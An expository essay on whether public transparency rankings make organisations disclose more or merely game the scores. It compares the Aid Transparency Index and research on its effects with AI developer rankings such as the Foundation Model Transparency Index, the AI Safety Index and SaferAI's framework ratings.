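# Whether public transparency rankings make AI developers disclose more or invite gaming

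## What transparency rankings are and how they are meant to work

A transparency ranking is a public comparison of organisations by how much they disclose about what they do. The compiler is usually a charity or a university group, far smaller and poorer than the organisations it ranks, such as governments that give foreign aid or companies that build artificial intelligence. It cannot force them to disclose more. It publishes scores, repeats the exercise every year or two, and relies on low-scoring organisations wanting to rank higher.

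A ranking is normally based on an index, which gives each organisation a score that the compiler builds by combining many indicators. An indicator is one question with a rule for what earns points, such as whether a company has disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model. The compiler can present the scores as a ranking or a rating. A ranking orders the organisations against one another, so one can climb only by passing another. A rating gives each organisation a grade or band based on a fixed standard, so in principle all of them can pass or all can fail.

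### Foreign aid

An index has ranked aid donors on transparency since 2011. In *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, Weaver (2018) recalls how hard it was a decade earlier, before the index existed, to find out how much aid was going to Kenya, who received it and what it paid for. The figures were in a database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Using it required a fast internet connection and a command of accounting jargon, and the numbers were highly aggregated. A few donors' information offices supplied project documents on paper, for a fee. Recipient governments often knew little more. A Malawian finance official told Weaver in 2010 that the ministry did not really know where the aid in its own country was or who was running it.

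Two organisations founded in 2008 tried to change this. Publish What You Fund is a UK charity that campaigns for donors to make their spending public. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) is a voluntary scheme of donors, recipient governments and charities, and its main product is a common data format. A donor that uses the format publishes files listing its projects with their budgets, dates, places and implementing organisations. Because all the files have the same structure, a computer can combine them. Publish What You Fund scores donors largely on how much they publish in this format.

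In late 2011, at a high-level forum on aid effectiveness in Busan, South Korea, the donors agreed to publish timely, comprehensive and forward-looking information about their aid, electronically and in a common open standard, and to have this fully working by December 2015. The agreement carried no penalties, but outsiders could check whether donors kept it. Publish What You Fund began ranking donors in 2011, in what became the Aid Transparency Index. *The promise* (Weaver, 2020) reports that the charity was scoring 47 donors on 35 indicators by the 2020 edition. It also puts the charity's size at fewer than ten staff, with a budget of around £600,000 in 2017. Some of the donors on its list spend billions a year. Any influence the charity had over them did not come from money or legal authority, so its record is useful to anyone who wants to rank AI companies from an equally weak position.

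### AI developers

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad mass of data, on which people build many different products. Researchers at Stanford lead the index with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. The first edition, released in October 2023, covered 10 companies. The second, in May 2024, covered 14, and the third, in December 2025, covered 13, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Each edition has had 100 indicators, but the team rewrote many of them for 2025, so that year's scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

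*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups its indicators by stage of a model's supply chain. Upstream indicators cover what goes into the model, mainly data, human labour and computing power. Others cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. Downstream indicators cover how the developer distributes the model, which uses it forbids and what it knows about the model's effects. The team writes the indicators, chooses the companies, gathers and scores information, and then lets the companies correct the record or disclose more. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but since 2024 they have asked each company to submit a report.

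The AI Safety Index covers much more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, published the first edition in late 2024, covering six companies, and now publishes two a year. The latest edition, the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Seven outside experts review evidence on 37 indicators, drawn from public documents and a survey of the companies, and give each company a letter grade in six domains. Only one domain, information sharing, deals with disclosure as such, and it contains ten of the indicators. The other domains include companies' handling of current harms, their governance, and "existential safety", which concerns whether a company has a credible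 plan for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

These grades are a rating, since the experts apply absolute standards. But a publisher that chooses letter grades to avoid ranking companies will probably see them ranked anyway. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called the index a semiannual safety ranking, and the Institute's own summary reported that Meta had moved from sixth place to fourth.

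A third publisher, the French nonprofit SaferAI, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the public documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the ratings SaferAI released that July, which used a scale from 0% for a principle missing from the document to 100% for an exemplary one. In December, SaferAI released a larger assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

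The frameworks themselves followed a 2024 summit in Seoul, the closest AI has come to the promise donors made at Busan. Publish What You Fund could hold donors to a promise that covered most of what it scored, but AI developers had made no comparable promise about their training data or computing power when the Stanford team began to score them on both. Developers also have commercial rivals, which aid agencies mostly do not.

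### Disclosure, transparency and safe conduct

Disclosure means making information public. Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn what they need to know. Safe conduct is separate from both, and a developer can do well on one of the three while doing poorly on another.

A well-made transparency index should score how fully a developer discloses a safety practice, even if the practice is very poor. Suppose a developer publishes a complete account of how it checked whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two employees spent an afternoon on the check, nobody outside the company looked at their work, and the model went on sale the next morning. The developer should still get full marks for this item because any reader can learn exactly what it did, though publishing the account did not improve the check.

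The Stanford indicators are designed to measure what developers disclose. One of the original hundred, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives as an example, is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, the human work of producing and labelling training material. A developer earns the point only by publishing its wages, however high or low they are. This is the right rule for measuring transparency, but readers would be wrong to treat the total score as a measure of good behaviour.

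Disclosure can also fall short of transparency. The OECD's aid database was public in 2008, but hardly anyone could use it to answer a question. In AI, Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to publish the results of many tests on their flagship models but often say too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the test material. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects a model's ability or the presence of the test questions in its training data.

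The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades show that a company can do better at disclosure than at safety. All nine companies got a better grade for information sharing than for existential safety. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, got a B+ for the first and a D+ for the second. Some of that gap may come from the graders, who could hold a plan for controlling very advanced AI to a harder standard than a habit of publishing documents. But the Institute also concludes, from the public messaging and commercial behaviour of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. This is a more direct problem for SaferAI's ratings, which rest entirely on what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, and add that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

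Disclosure lets people outside a company object to practices they would otherwise not know about, such as a test that lasted only one afternoon. But it improves conduct only if somebody reacts, either to the information or to the score, so a theory of rankings has to explain who reacts and why the company should care.

### How a published score could change conduct

The best-known account comes from political science and concerns governments. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a set of studies on what they call global performance indicators, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that regular public comparison works by making officials worry about reputation. Much of the effect comes from repetition, because attention to a critical report fades after a few weeks, whereas a ranking is published again with the same names and everyone can see who has moved. On this account, the pressure can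 reach an organisation through its professional peers, the people who control its money or make its laws, or markets, which for a company means customers and investors.

A ranking can create peer pressure even if no outsider acts on it. The head of an aid agency who sees a rival ranked several places higher, then meets its director at a conference, may want to do better. Dealing with the compilers can also teach staff what good disclosure looks like, so some of the change comes from learning rather than embarrassment. Honig and Weaver concluded in *A Race to the Top?* (2020) that the Aid Transparency Index worked mainly in these ways. In AI, the pressure would come through researchers who care what colleagues at other laboratories think and who can change employers. Stelling and colleagues expect reputation to matter most where it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Rankings can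 affect hiring only if the people a company wants to recruit know the scores and take them seriously.

Legislators, finance ministries and regulators have stronger tools than public shaming. In foreign aid, a parliamentary committee that already wants more openness can cite a poor score in a budget hearing as a specific complaint backed by an outside body. For AI, the list of indicators may matter more to lawmakers than the score. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of their index informed the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. An index could have a large effect through legislation even if it shamed no company into publishing anything voluntarily.

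Customers and investors matter more for AI than for aid, where the people who receive the service do not pay for it and can rarely switch providers. A bank choosing between two models can ask both suppliers for documents and use an index to see which one withholds more. Investors can look for risks that a company has not mentioned. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on upstream indicators as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website. Business buyers may be demanding the information. It is equally possible that these four companies have less to lose by publishing it, since they attract fewer rivals and lawsuits than the makers of the most popular chatbots. A comparison at one point in time cannot separate the two explanations.

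The routes call for somewhat different products. Peers respond to a visible ranking of names they recognise, a legislator needs to know which facts are missing, and a customer needs the facts themselves. A compiler who has not decided which of these audiences to influence can easily produce a single number that suits none of them.

### Forms of gaming

All of this pressure lands on the score, and a score is often cheaper to change than the thing behind it. Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the compiler set out to measure. It takes several forms:

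- Box-ticking: the organisation publishes text that satisfies an indicator's wording and tells readers little.
- Effort shifting: the organisation improves what the index scores by neglecting what it does not score.
- Publishing just before the deadline: the organisation puts information out in time for the scoring and lets it go stale afterwards.
- Pressing or deceiving the scorer: the organisation lobbies, threatens or misleads the people who award the points.
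- Refusing to take part: the organisation withholds the reports or answers that the scorers rely on, so that it drops out of the comparison or can dismiss its score as incomplete.

The definition does not depend on motive. A donor that publishes its project budgets only to raise its ranking has still released information that anyone can use. A company can also write empty text in good faith. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to major decisions like pausing development. Companies may choose such wording because the science is unsettled. But if an indicator gives a point for any mention of a pause, this wording earns the point even though readers still cannot tell what the company would do.

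Refusing to take part is the most visible form of gaming in AI so far, though it fits the definition least well because it rarely raises a score. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the Stanford team contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers scored six companies anyway, using information they gathered themselves. By contrast, five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its December 2025 edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A company may also decline because the forms take weeks of staff time, so refusal alone is weak evidence of bad faith.

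A developer can raise its transparency score by starting to publish facts that outsiders need or by studying the indicators and writing to match their wording, and the total score does not show which it did. Do transparency rankings mostly lead developers to disclose more useful facts or to write to the indicators, and how can the people who build the rankings get more useful disclosure?

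## Testing whether the Aid Transparency Index changed what donors publish

Donors publish much more about their aid than they did in 2010, and Publish What You Fund has ranked them for most of the years since. The ranking may have caused some of the increase, but it began in the year donors made their promise in Busan, when many governments were putting official data online anyway. To isolate the ranking's effect, a researcher has to estimate how much the same donors would have published without it.

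### How to test a ranking's effect

Rising scores from one edition of the index to the next are not enough to show that it changed what donors publish. Scores can also rise through gaming, or because the compiler rewrote the questions, as the Stanford team did in 2025. A fair test needs an outcome that somebody else measures for other reasons and that the ranked organisations are not trying to raise. It also needs measurements from several years before the first ranking. Anyone planning a new ranking can record a baseline before telling the organisations about it, which is much easier than reconstructing one later.

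The researcher then compares each organisation with its own past. Comparing ranked organisations with unranked ones at a single date is misleading, because compilers choose to rank the biggest and best-known ones. A large donor with a well-staffed data office probably published more than a small one before anyone ranked either.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the ranking's effect from that of everything else that changed in those years. Suppose a ranked donor filled in 60% of its project records before the ranking and 75% afterwards, while unranked donors went from 50% to 60%. If the ranked donor would also have gained 10 points without the ranking, the ranking accounts for only 5 of its 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends entirely on the assumption that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the ranking. Researchers can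 partly check that assumption by seeing whether the two groups improved at similar rates before the ranking began.

That leaves causes that affected only the ranked organisations at about the time the ranking started, such as a new law or a new director. Statistics cannot separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the ranking, so the researcher has to look for such causes one by one and ask staff why their organisations changed. The answers need some caution, since staff who work on transparency have an interest in crediting a ranking that makes their work look important.

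### What Honig and Weaver measured

In *A Race to the Top?* (*International Organization*, 2019), Honig and Weaver tested whether the Aid Transparency Index changed what donors publish. They studied 84 aid agencies from 2006 to 2013, a period that covers five years before the first ranking and three years with rankings.

They measured the outcome with a scale from AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia that compiles databases of aid projects. The scale measures how completely an agency fills in four fields in its project records. Publish What You Fund does not score agencies on this scale, so an agency that wanted only a better rank had little reason to try to improve its result. If the result rose after the charity began ranking the agency, the rise is unlikely to have come from writing to the charity's indicators. The scale is crude, though, since a field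 can be complete and still contain almost no useful information.

In words, their statistical model is:

*completeness = the agency's own level + the year's own level + effect of the ranking (counted only in years when the index covers the agency) + everything else*

The first two terms are fixed effects. Each agency gets its own constant, which accounts for whatever about it stays the same throughout, such as its size or its country's habits of secrecy. Each year also gets a constant, which accounts for whatever moved all the agencies together, such as the general spread of open data. This leaves the change in an agency's completeness after the index began to cover it, beyond the change in the other agencies over the same years.

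Fixed effects do not control for causes that changed over time in only some agencies, such as US policy. In 2009 President Obama issued a memorandum on transparency and open government, and that December the White House issued a directive to all departments. Both came before the first ranking and applied only to US agencies. If those agencies took two or three years to act on the orders, the model's estimate of the ranking's effect would include some of their response.

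Honig and Weaver expected agencies to respond differently, so they also estimated the effect separately for agencies whose main job is aid and for those, such as foreign or finance ministries, for which aid is secondary. Within each group, they let the effect vary with a score for the agency's independence from direct control by politicians.

### The size of the effect

For an agency whose main job is aid, the estimated effect of being in the index is −9.038 + 37.97 × independence, in points on AidData's scale. The effect therefore depends heavily on which agency one has in mind:

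| Independence score | Calculation | Estimated effect on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.038 + 0 | −9.0 points |
| 0.238 | −9.038 + 9.038 | 0 |
| 0.375 (median) | −9.038 + 14.239 | +5.2 points |
| 0.5 (75th percentile) | −9.038 + 18.985 | +9.9 points |

The estimated gain of 5 points for the median agency is not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it even if the ranking had no effect. The study therefore does not establish that the index changed a typical aid agency. The evidence for an effect comes from the more independent agencies, where the estimated gain reaches about 10 points.

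Taken literally, the formula also implies that the ranking made the least independent agencies publish less. This result is more likely to come from the model than from, say, ministers reacting to a bad score by telling officials to stop helping outsiders. The model assumes that each step up in independence adds the same amount to the effect, and a straight line fitted mostly to agencies in the middle can easily be wrong at the ends. The same caution applies to its estimates for very independent agencies. A footnote in the article gives the net effect as the sum of the two coefficients, about 29 points. That sum is right only for an agency with an independence score of 1, twice the score of an agency at the 75th percentile, so it isn't a general estimate of the index's effect.

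Among agencies for which aid is secondary, independence made no comparable difference.

### Peers or legislators

Honig and Weaver infer from these results that pressure from peers mattered more than pressure from legislators. In their estimates, the index had a stronger effect on more independent agencies. If it had worked mainly through members of parliament who quoted poor scores at budget hearings, agencies under the tightest political control would have had the most reason to respond. The difference between dedicated aid agencies and other donor organisations also fits the peer-pressure explanation. Officials at a dedicated aid agency spend their careers among other aid officials and care what they think, whereas officials at a finance ministry that runs a few aid programmes care more about their reputation outside the aid community.

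This reasoning has a weakness, because independence also determines what an agency can do. Suppose staff at two agencies are equally embarrassed by a low rank, but one agency can publish its project budgets next month and the other needs a minister's permission and never gets it. The independent agency would improve more even though the motive was the same. This difference could also appear if legislators had pressed both agencies equally hard. The regression cannot separate wanting to publish from being free to publish, so much of the case for peer pressure has to come from what people told the researchers.

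Honig and Weaver draw on 465 interviews. Of the interviewees, 186 knew the index, and 125 of those credited it with some influence, which is two thirds of the people who knew it but only 27% of everyone interviewed. Those who credited it mostly worked in donor capitals. The abstract mentions a smaller number, over 150 "key informant interviews" between 2010 and 2017.

The low overall awareness is consistent with the peer explanation, because officials at headquarters decide what to publish. But the 125 are a poor measure of how strong the influence was. People who know a specialist index well enough to discuss it are disproportionately those who work on transparency, and they are reporting on their own and their colleagues' motives. The interviews are better evidence of how the index influenced donors when it did, and they support Honig and Weaver's conclusion that it worked mainly through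 norms, learning and peer pressure among senior staff.

One concrete case is the rivalry between two US agencies. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was for decades the main American aid agency. The Millennium Challenge Corporation is much smaller and makes large grants to a limited number of poor countries. Publish What You Fund scored the two separately, and in 2013 the smaller agency came first in the whole index, well ahead of USAID. Both agencies answered to the same president and Congress, so USAID could not blame national law or American politics for its lower ranking. In July 2015, USAID published a plan for managing the cost of reporting in the IATI format.

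Because so much was the same for both agencies, their rivalry is good evidence for peer pressure, but it is less useful for ruling out pressure from legislators. Congress was also interested in aid data. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the quality of the government's aid website. An official who wanted to overtake a rival could also mention the Senate's interest when asking for money, and it would be hard for anyone, including the official, to tell which argument had worked.

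### How far the estimate can be trusted

The most serious problem is that the donors Publish What You Fund never ranked don't make a plausible comparison group. It set out to cover the major donors, so any it left out differed in size and importance. The model therefore has to compare agencies in the index with agencies that the index did not yet cover. This works if, without the ranking, agencies added later would have followed the same trend in publishing as those added earlier. It works less well if the ranking's effect builds up over several years, because agencies already responding to the ranking then become part of the comparison for newcomers.

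The Busan agreement makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the index. The year constants remove the agreement's influence only if all agencies acted on it equally fast. An independent agency can probably carry out an international promise sooner than one that needs its minister's approval for each step. If so, some of the extra improvement among independent agencies came from Busan. The study also ends in 2013, two years before the donors' own deadline, so it misses any improvement by agencies that left the work until late.

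Only 56 of the 84 agencies appear on AidData's scale, so the estimates provide no direct evidence about the other 28. If those agencies are missing because they reported little to anyone, the study leaves out the donors with the most room to improve.

The median score among the agencies that do appear was already 89 out of 100, so an agency at the median could gain at most 11 points, and most of any measurable improvement had to come from lower-scoring agencies. This ceiling probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. An agency whose four fields were already nearly complete might have responded to the ranking by publishing contracts or evaluations, which would have barely changed its score.

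AidData's scale also has a slightly negative correlation with the index scores, of −0.145. The two measures therefore share about 2% of their variation (the correlation squared), so you can infer almost nothing about how complete an agency's AidData records are from its index score. This is partly because the two measures depend on different things. Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* (2026) describes tests of the quality of a donor's IATI files and of how often the donor updates them, along with a manual survey of other documents. An agency could keep complete project records for years without publishing them in that format, and would then do well with AidData and badly in the index.

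The low correlation confirms that the outcome does not simply duplicate the index, but it also means that the study did not test whether donors improved on what the charity was asking for. It found a change in one narrow kind of record-keeping, in some agencies, that the index hardly measures. Perhaps the ranking raised attention to data generally, and project records improved along with everything else. Or independent agencies may have been improving their records in those years for their own reasons. A stronger test would have used an outcome close to the charity's aims but measured by someone else, such as whether an outsider could find the budget of a randomly chosen project.

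Honig and Weaver disclose ties to Publish What You Fund. These ties matter little for the regression, since another researcher could rerun it on the same records, but they matter more for the interviews, where the researchers decide whom to approach and what counts as crediting the index.

The journal issued a correction to *A Race to the Top?* three weeks after publication. The errors, which the correction attributes to the production process, include mislabelled figures, a wrong model number and 16 references that should not have been there. The estimates did not change. The corrected text is still unclear about model 8. The footnote gives it as the source of the coefficients used above, but the corrected paragraph lists models 6 and 8 for aid and non-aid agencies "respectively", which would make model 8 the one for non-aid agencies. The regression table is the better source for anyone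 reusing the numbers.

When Publish What You Fund (2025) explained why it could not afford a 2026 edition of the index, it said that peer-reviewed research had demonstrated the index's power in shaping norms of transparency. Honig and Weaver's interviews support a claim about norms among senior staff in donor capitals. Their evidence that the index changed what donors published is weaker and is limited to independent aid agencies in the index's first three years.

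### Index scores up to 2026

Nobody has repeated the statistical test for later years, so the evidence since 2013 is mainly the charity's own scores. These are not an independent measure of the outcome, but they show when donors improved and which ones later declined.

Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* reported that the index had recorded an improvement in every edition until 2022, when overall transparency slipped slightly from its 2020 level. Devex, a news site on international development, suggested that the pandemic had reduced agencies' capacity. Yet 31 of the roughly 50 organisations scored "good" or "very good" in 2022, the highest number up to then according to Publish What You Fund.

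Both can be true because a donor's score can fall while it still counts as a good performer. For example, the UK government created the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in 2020 by merging the Department for International Development, a dedicated aid agency, into the foreign ministry. Publish What You Fund (2022) scored the new ministry 13.5 points below the old department's 2020 score, a drop from "very good" to "good". This lowered the average but left the number of good performers unchanged.

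Scores in 2024 were the highest the charity had ever recorded, but it had reviewed its scoring method in 2023, so comparisons with the 2022 edition need some caution. In March 2025 the charity announced that it had failed to raise the $300,000 it needed for another edition. It later revived the index by charging organisations to take part.

The 2026 edition came out on 4 November and ranked 33 organisations. Multilateral bodies, which belong to many governments jointly, took the top five places. allAfrica's *African Development Bank's Sovereign Portfolio Tops World Transparency Ranking* (2026), a statement from the bank, gives its score as 98.8 out of 100, with the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank's International Development Association tied on 97.1. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that 20 of the 33 were rated "good" or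 "very good". That is 61%, almost the same share as in 2022, but the 2026 group was much smaller and the charity had assembled it differently.

The three governments that give the most aid all did worse than in 2024. Gary Forster, the charity's chief executive, gives these scores:

| Donor | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (development ministry and its agency GIZ) | 75.2 | 59.7 | −15.5 |
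| UK (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office) | 82.9 | 69.0 | −13.9 |
| US (State Department) | 48.6 | 42.6 | −6.0 |

Forster also compares the State Department, now the only US agency in the index, with USAID, whose 2024 score was 23.5 points higher than the State Department's latest score. Most of that gap already existed in 2024, when USAID scored 66.1, 17.5 points above the State Department. The other 6 points come from a fall in the State Department's own score. American aid used to have a fairly open agency in charge and now has a less open one, which is a loss to anyone who wants the data. But the gap does not mean that any single organisation cut what it publishes by 23.5 points.

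Part of the remaining decline may come from a change in how the charity scored donors. In earlier editions it sent donors detailed feedback between a first and a final assessment. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* explains that in 2026 the charity offered this feedback only to organisations that paid, and scored the other major donors without it. Feedback had raised scores by six points on average in 2024, so losing it could account for the State Department's entire fall if the department did not pay. The German and British declines are more than twice that average gain, so at least some of each is probably real.

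Budget cuts are the obvious outside cause. The OECD (2026) reported that direct aid for core development programmes, which excludes humanitarian relief, debt relief and refugee costs, fell by 26.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record. Agencies that are closing programmes may have few staff to spare for publishing data. Forster answers that a donor with a smaller budget still knows what it intends to spend and could publish that. The missing items give this argument some support. All three donors still publish much of what they have spent, and the information they have stopped publishing, or never published, is mainly about the future, such as forward budgets, country strategies and objectives. If a shortage of staff were the whole explanation, records of past spending should have suffered as well. A government that is making cuts also has a political reason not to publish its plans.

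The UK and US cases offer a rough check on Honig and Weaver's finding that dedicated aid agencies respond to the ranking in a way other bodies do not. If that is right, moving aid into a foreign ministry should weaken the ranking's influence, and the British score did drop after the 2020 merger. But by 2024 the merged ministry was back in the "very good" band with 82.9, though its score later fell again. Germany, which kept a separate development ministry, lost more points than the UK between 2024 and 2026. Where aid sits in the government may matter, but something else must have driven much of this movement.

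By contrast, Spain's aid agency, AECID, gained 57.7 points, the largest rise in the index's history, so it cannot have scored more than 42.3 in 2024. This shows how fast a donor can improve when it starts from a low base and its leaders decide to act, but not whether the ranking prompted that decision. Some donors do work towards a better rating. In *The goal is “Good”* (Cavenett, 2026), an interview published by the charity, the French Development Agency describes its work for the 2026 edition as an effort to reach the "good" band.

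Some of the gains also fade. Forster argues in Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled* that data quality improves when the index is running and consistently slips between editions. The charity made this case while appealing for money and relied on its own assessments as evidence, but the claim is consistent with the warnings it gave in 2022. If donors' data gets worse when nobody is scoring it, the ranking must be having some effect on what they publish. However, the same pattern would appear if donors tidied up their files for the assessment and then neglected them. A compiler could measure how much of the improvement lasts by running the same automatic checks at unannounced dates, including in years without a ranking.

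## Checking whether the published aid data was used

A ranking can improve aid only if the score pushes a donor to publish more, somebody uses the new information, and that use changes what the donor or the recipient government does. Honig and Weaver tested whether the ranking led to more complete records, and found a clear effect only among the more independent aid agencies. They did not test whether anyone used the data. The Aid Transparency Index doesn't measure use either, because it scores what donors supply. Weaver made this point in an otherwise admiring comment on the 2020 edition. She asked the charity to find out whether donors use open data in their own decisions, and to survey people in recipient countries about whether it helps them.

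### Use in recipient countries

During the pandemic, the consultancy Oxford Policy Management carried out an evaluation to help the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity that had funded IATI and other work on aid transparency, decide what to fund next. *Evaluating aid transparency* (Glennie, Culver and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with people who publish, promote or use aid data, some working internationally and others in the two case-study countries, Ghana and Tanzania. It gives the total as 57 interviews, but its own table adds up to 48. Interviewees could suggest other people to interview, which should have made users of the data easier to find.

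The evaluators found hardly any use of the published IATI data. They had planned to collect cases where it had made a difference in Ghana and Tanzania and trace each one back to its causes, but they dropped the exercise because they found no cases to trace. They approached civil society organisations that might have wanted the data, and none used it. The few people in recipient countries who knew of IATI mostly worked in finance ministries. Officials who did use aid data used it more to check other figures than to press donors for changes.

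Interviewees gave practical reasons why the data was little used. IATI's registry is a list of links to donors' files, so an ordinary user cannot search it for an answer. Its founders expected others to build tools for it, but few did. The files rarely showed which district a project was in, often gave the amount promised but not the amount spent, and contained almost nothing about results. Figures from a donor's headquarters could also contradict those its local office gave the government. An official in Tanzania or Ghana could ask the local office instead of using IATI.

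Even among the top ten donors in the Aid Transparency Index, Glennie and colleagues found no consistent effort to inform people in recipient countries, and finding information took work and technical knowledge. They also cite a 2019 study in which 58% of organisations publishing to IATI had no way to get feedback from users. The evaluators describe agencies as doing enough to "tick the box". The files held real budgets and dates, so this was milder than publishing empty text, but most of the people they were meant for could not access them.

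The evaluators acknowledge that two countries cannot represent all recipients, and a search that finds no users does not prove that there are none. Publish What You Fund, for instance, reported after a visit to Nigeria that officials had used aid data in policy and civil society groups had used it to challenge projects. Still, the funder and many of the interviewees had reason to hope for success stories, so the finding of very low use is fairly credible. It is harder to say how much the data is to blame, because aid had fallen from 10–15% of national income at the turn of the century to 2–5%, which gave officials less reason to study it.

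Donors benefited more from the data than recipients did, mainly because a common format made donors' own records easier to compare. Publish What You Fund revised its account of how its work has an effect, and now expects most of that effect to be inside donor agencies. Some interviewees thought it unfair to judge transparency by results, because the public has a right to know how governments spend public money. That is a good argument for disclosure, but relying on it means giving up the original promise that disclosure would make aid work better.

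The evaluators also heard that closer scrutiny may be one of several pressures on managers to favour large, safe projects over pilots. Weaver reports a related complaint from donor staff that conforming to the index sometimes discouraged them from using systems better suited to their own organisation. Nobody has measured how common either effect is.

### The public in donor countries

Donor officials told the evaluators that their main audience was the public at home, but the index is a poor guide to how well they serve that public. Reinsberg and Swedlund (2023), in *How transparent are aid agencies to their citizens?*, built a dataset of what agencies make available to their own citizens and found that it captured something different from existing measures of aid transparency. SDG Communicator's *Navigating the transparency dilemma* (2025), an article for aid agency communications staff,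 adds that agencies with good scores on the Aid Transparency Index do not necessarily do well in this dataset.

Openness might still help an agency by making voters more willing to pay for aid. *Transparency and citizen support for public agencies* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Swedlund, 2024) tested this in three survey experiments with 2,058 British citizens. In the first, randomly chosen respondents read that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office publishes its organisational structure, the names of the people who manage its aid and details of individual projects. The others read only that it was the main British aid agency. On a scale from 1 to 10, average support for giving aid through the ministry was 5.54 among those told what it publishes and 4.95 among the others, a difference of about 12%. The difference was largest among people who disliked aid or distrusted the civil service.

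The second experiment asked respondents to rate pairs of unnamed agencies, each of which disclosed or withheld six kinds of information. Disclosing any one kind raised support by about the same amount, roughly a tenth of the average rating. Disclosing how many staff an agency had and where they worked raised support about as much as explaining how it decided which countries got aid. An agency that disclosed all six kinds got nearly twice the support of one that disclosed none. In the third experiment, a promise of more transparency won about as much support as a promise to fight corruption or to focus on the poorest countries.

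Heinzel and colleagues conclude that policymakers have a lot of freedom to choose which transparency reforms to adopt. The same result is a problem for anyone worried about gaming, because respondents saw no data, and a sentence saying that an agency publishes information was enough to gain their approval. If voters reward every kind of disclosure equally, an agency has no reason to start with the kinds that are awkward or expensive, and a ranking's compiler cannot count on the public to notice the difference.

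The experiments also tested disclosure under favourable conditions. The researchers measured opinion only once, immediately after respondents read the text, and no text disclosed anything damaging, such as a failed project. Outside a survey, most people never hear what an aid agency publishes. The researchers also compared 22 European countries and found more support for raising aid budgets where agencies told their citizens more, but a comparison of so few countries cannot establish whether the openness led to the support or the support led to the openness.

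### When access to information improved projects

The strongest evidence that openness improves aid itself concerns access-to-information policies, which give anyone the right to request documents from an aid agency. A person with a question about a particular project asks for the document that might answer it, and the agency has to respond. A ranking's compiler instead draws up one list of items for every donor to publish and hopes that someone will want them.

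Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (2023), studied 20,686 projects that 12 donors financed in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. Donor staff or independent evaluators had rated each project on how far it met its objectives and how economically it used its resources. The researchers put these ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of adopting a policy.

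Adopting an access policy was associated with a rise of 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. Policies that let people appeal a refusal to an independent body were associated with a rise of 0.29 points, enough to lift a project from the 50th percentile to almost the 60th. Appeals probably matter because an official can turn down an awkward request on a technicality, and the person asking usually cannot tell whether the refusal was legitimate. After the Asian Development Bank introduced an appeals panel, the annual number of requests rose almost fortyfold and the share it refused fell by more than 90 percentage points.

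Appeals seldom came in time to rescue the project. Of the 71 that the World Bank decided between 2010 and mid-2019, only ten ended before the project did. The researchers think that appeals work mainly by making staff more careful about the next project. They describe an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın who in 2011 asked the World Bank about a disaster recovery project it had partly financed. The Bank refused, and she lost two appeals because the documents did not exist. But her case took up so much of the Ankara office's time that staff there began to follow internal rules more closely. World Bank projects that followed a successful appeal in the same country had better ratings, and staff spent a larger share of the budget on preparing and supervising them.

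The gain varied by country. It was about 0.39 points where citizens were most active in civic groups and the press was freest, and 0.18 where citizens were least active and the press least free. It was 0.33 points where corruption was worst and the rule of law weakest, but close to zero where corruption was low and the rule of law strong. Appeals therefore seem to help most where outsiders can act on what they learn and where there are still problems to find.

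Donors produce the ratings themselves, so staff can inflate them. Honig and colleagues repeated the analysis with an independent measure of World Bank projects and got similar results. The small number of donors is a harder problem. Nine of the twelve had an independent appeals process by 2016, and four of those nine, all development banks, introduced it between 2010 and 2012. Anything else that improved development banks in those years could look like an effect of appeals. The researchers found no consistent difference between the banks and the national agencies, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

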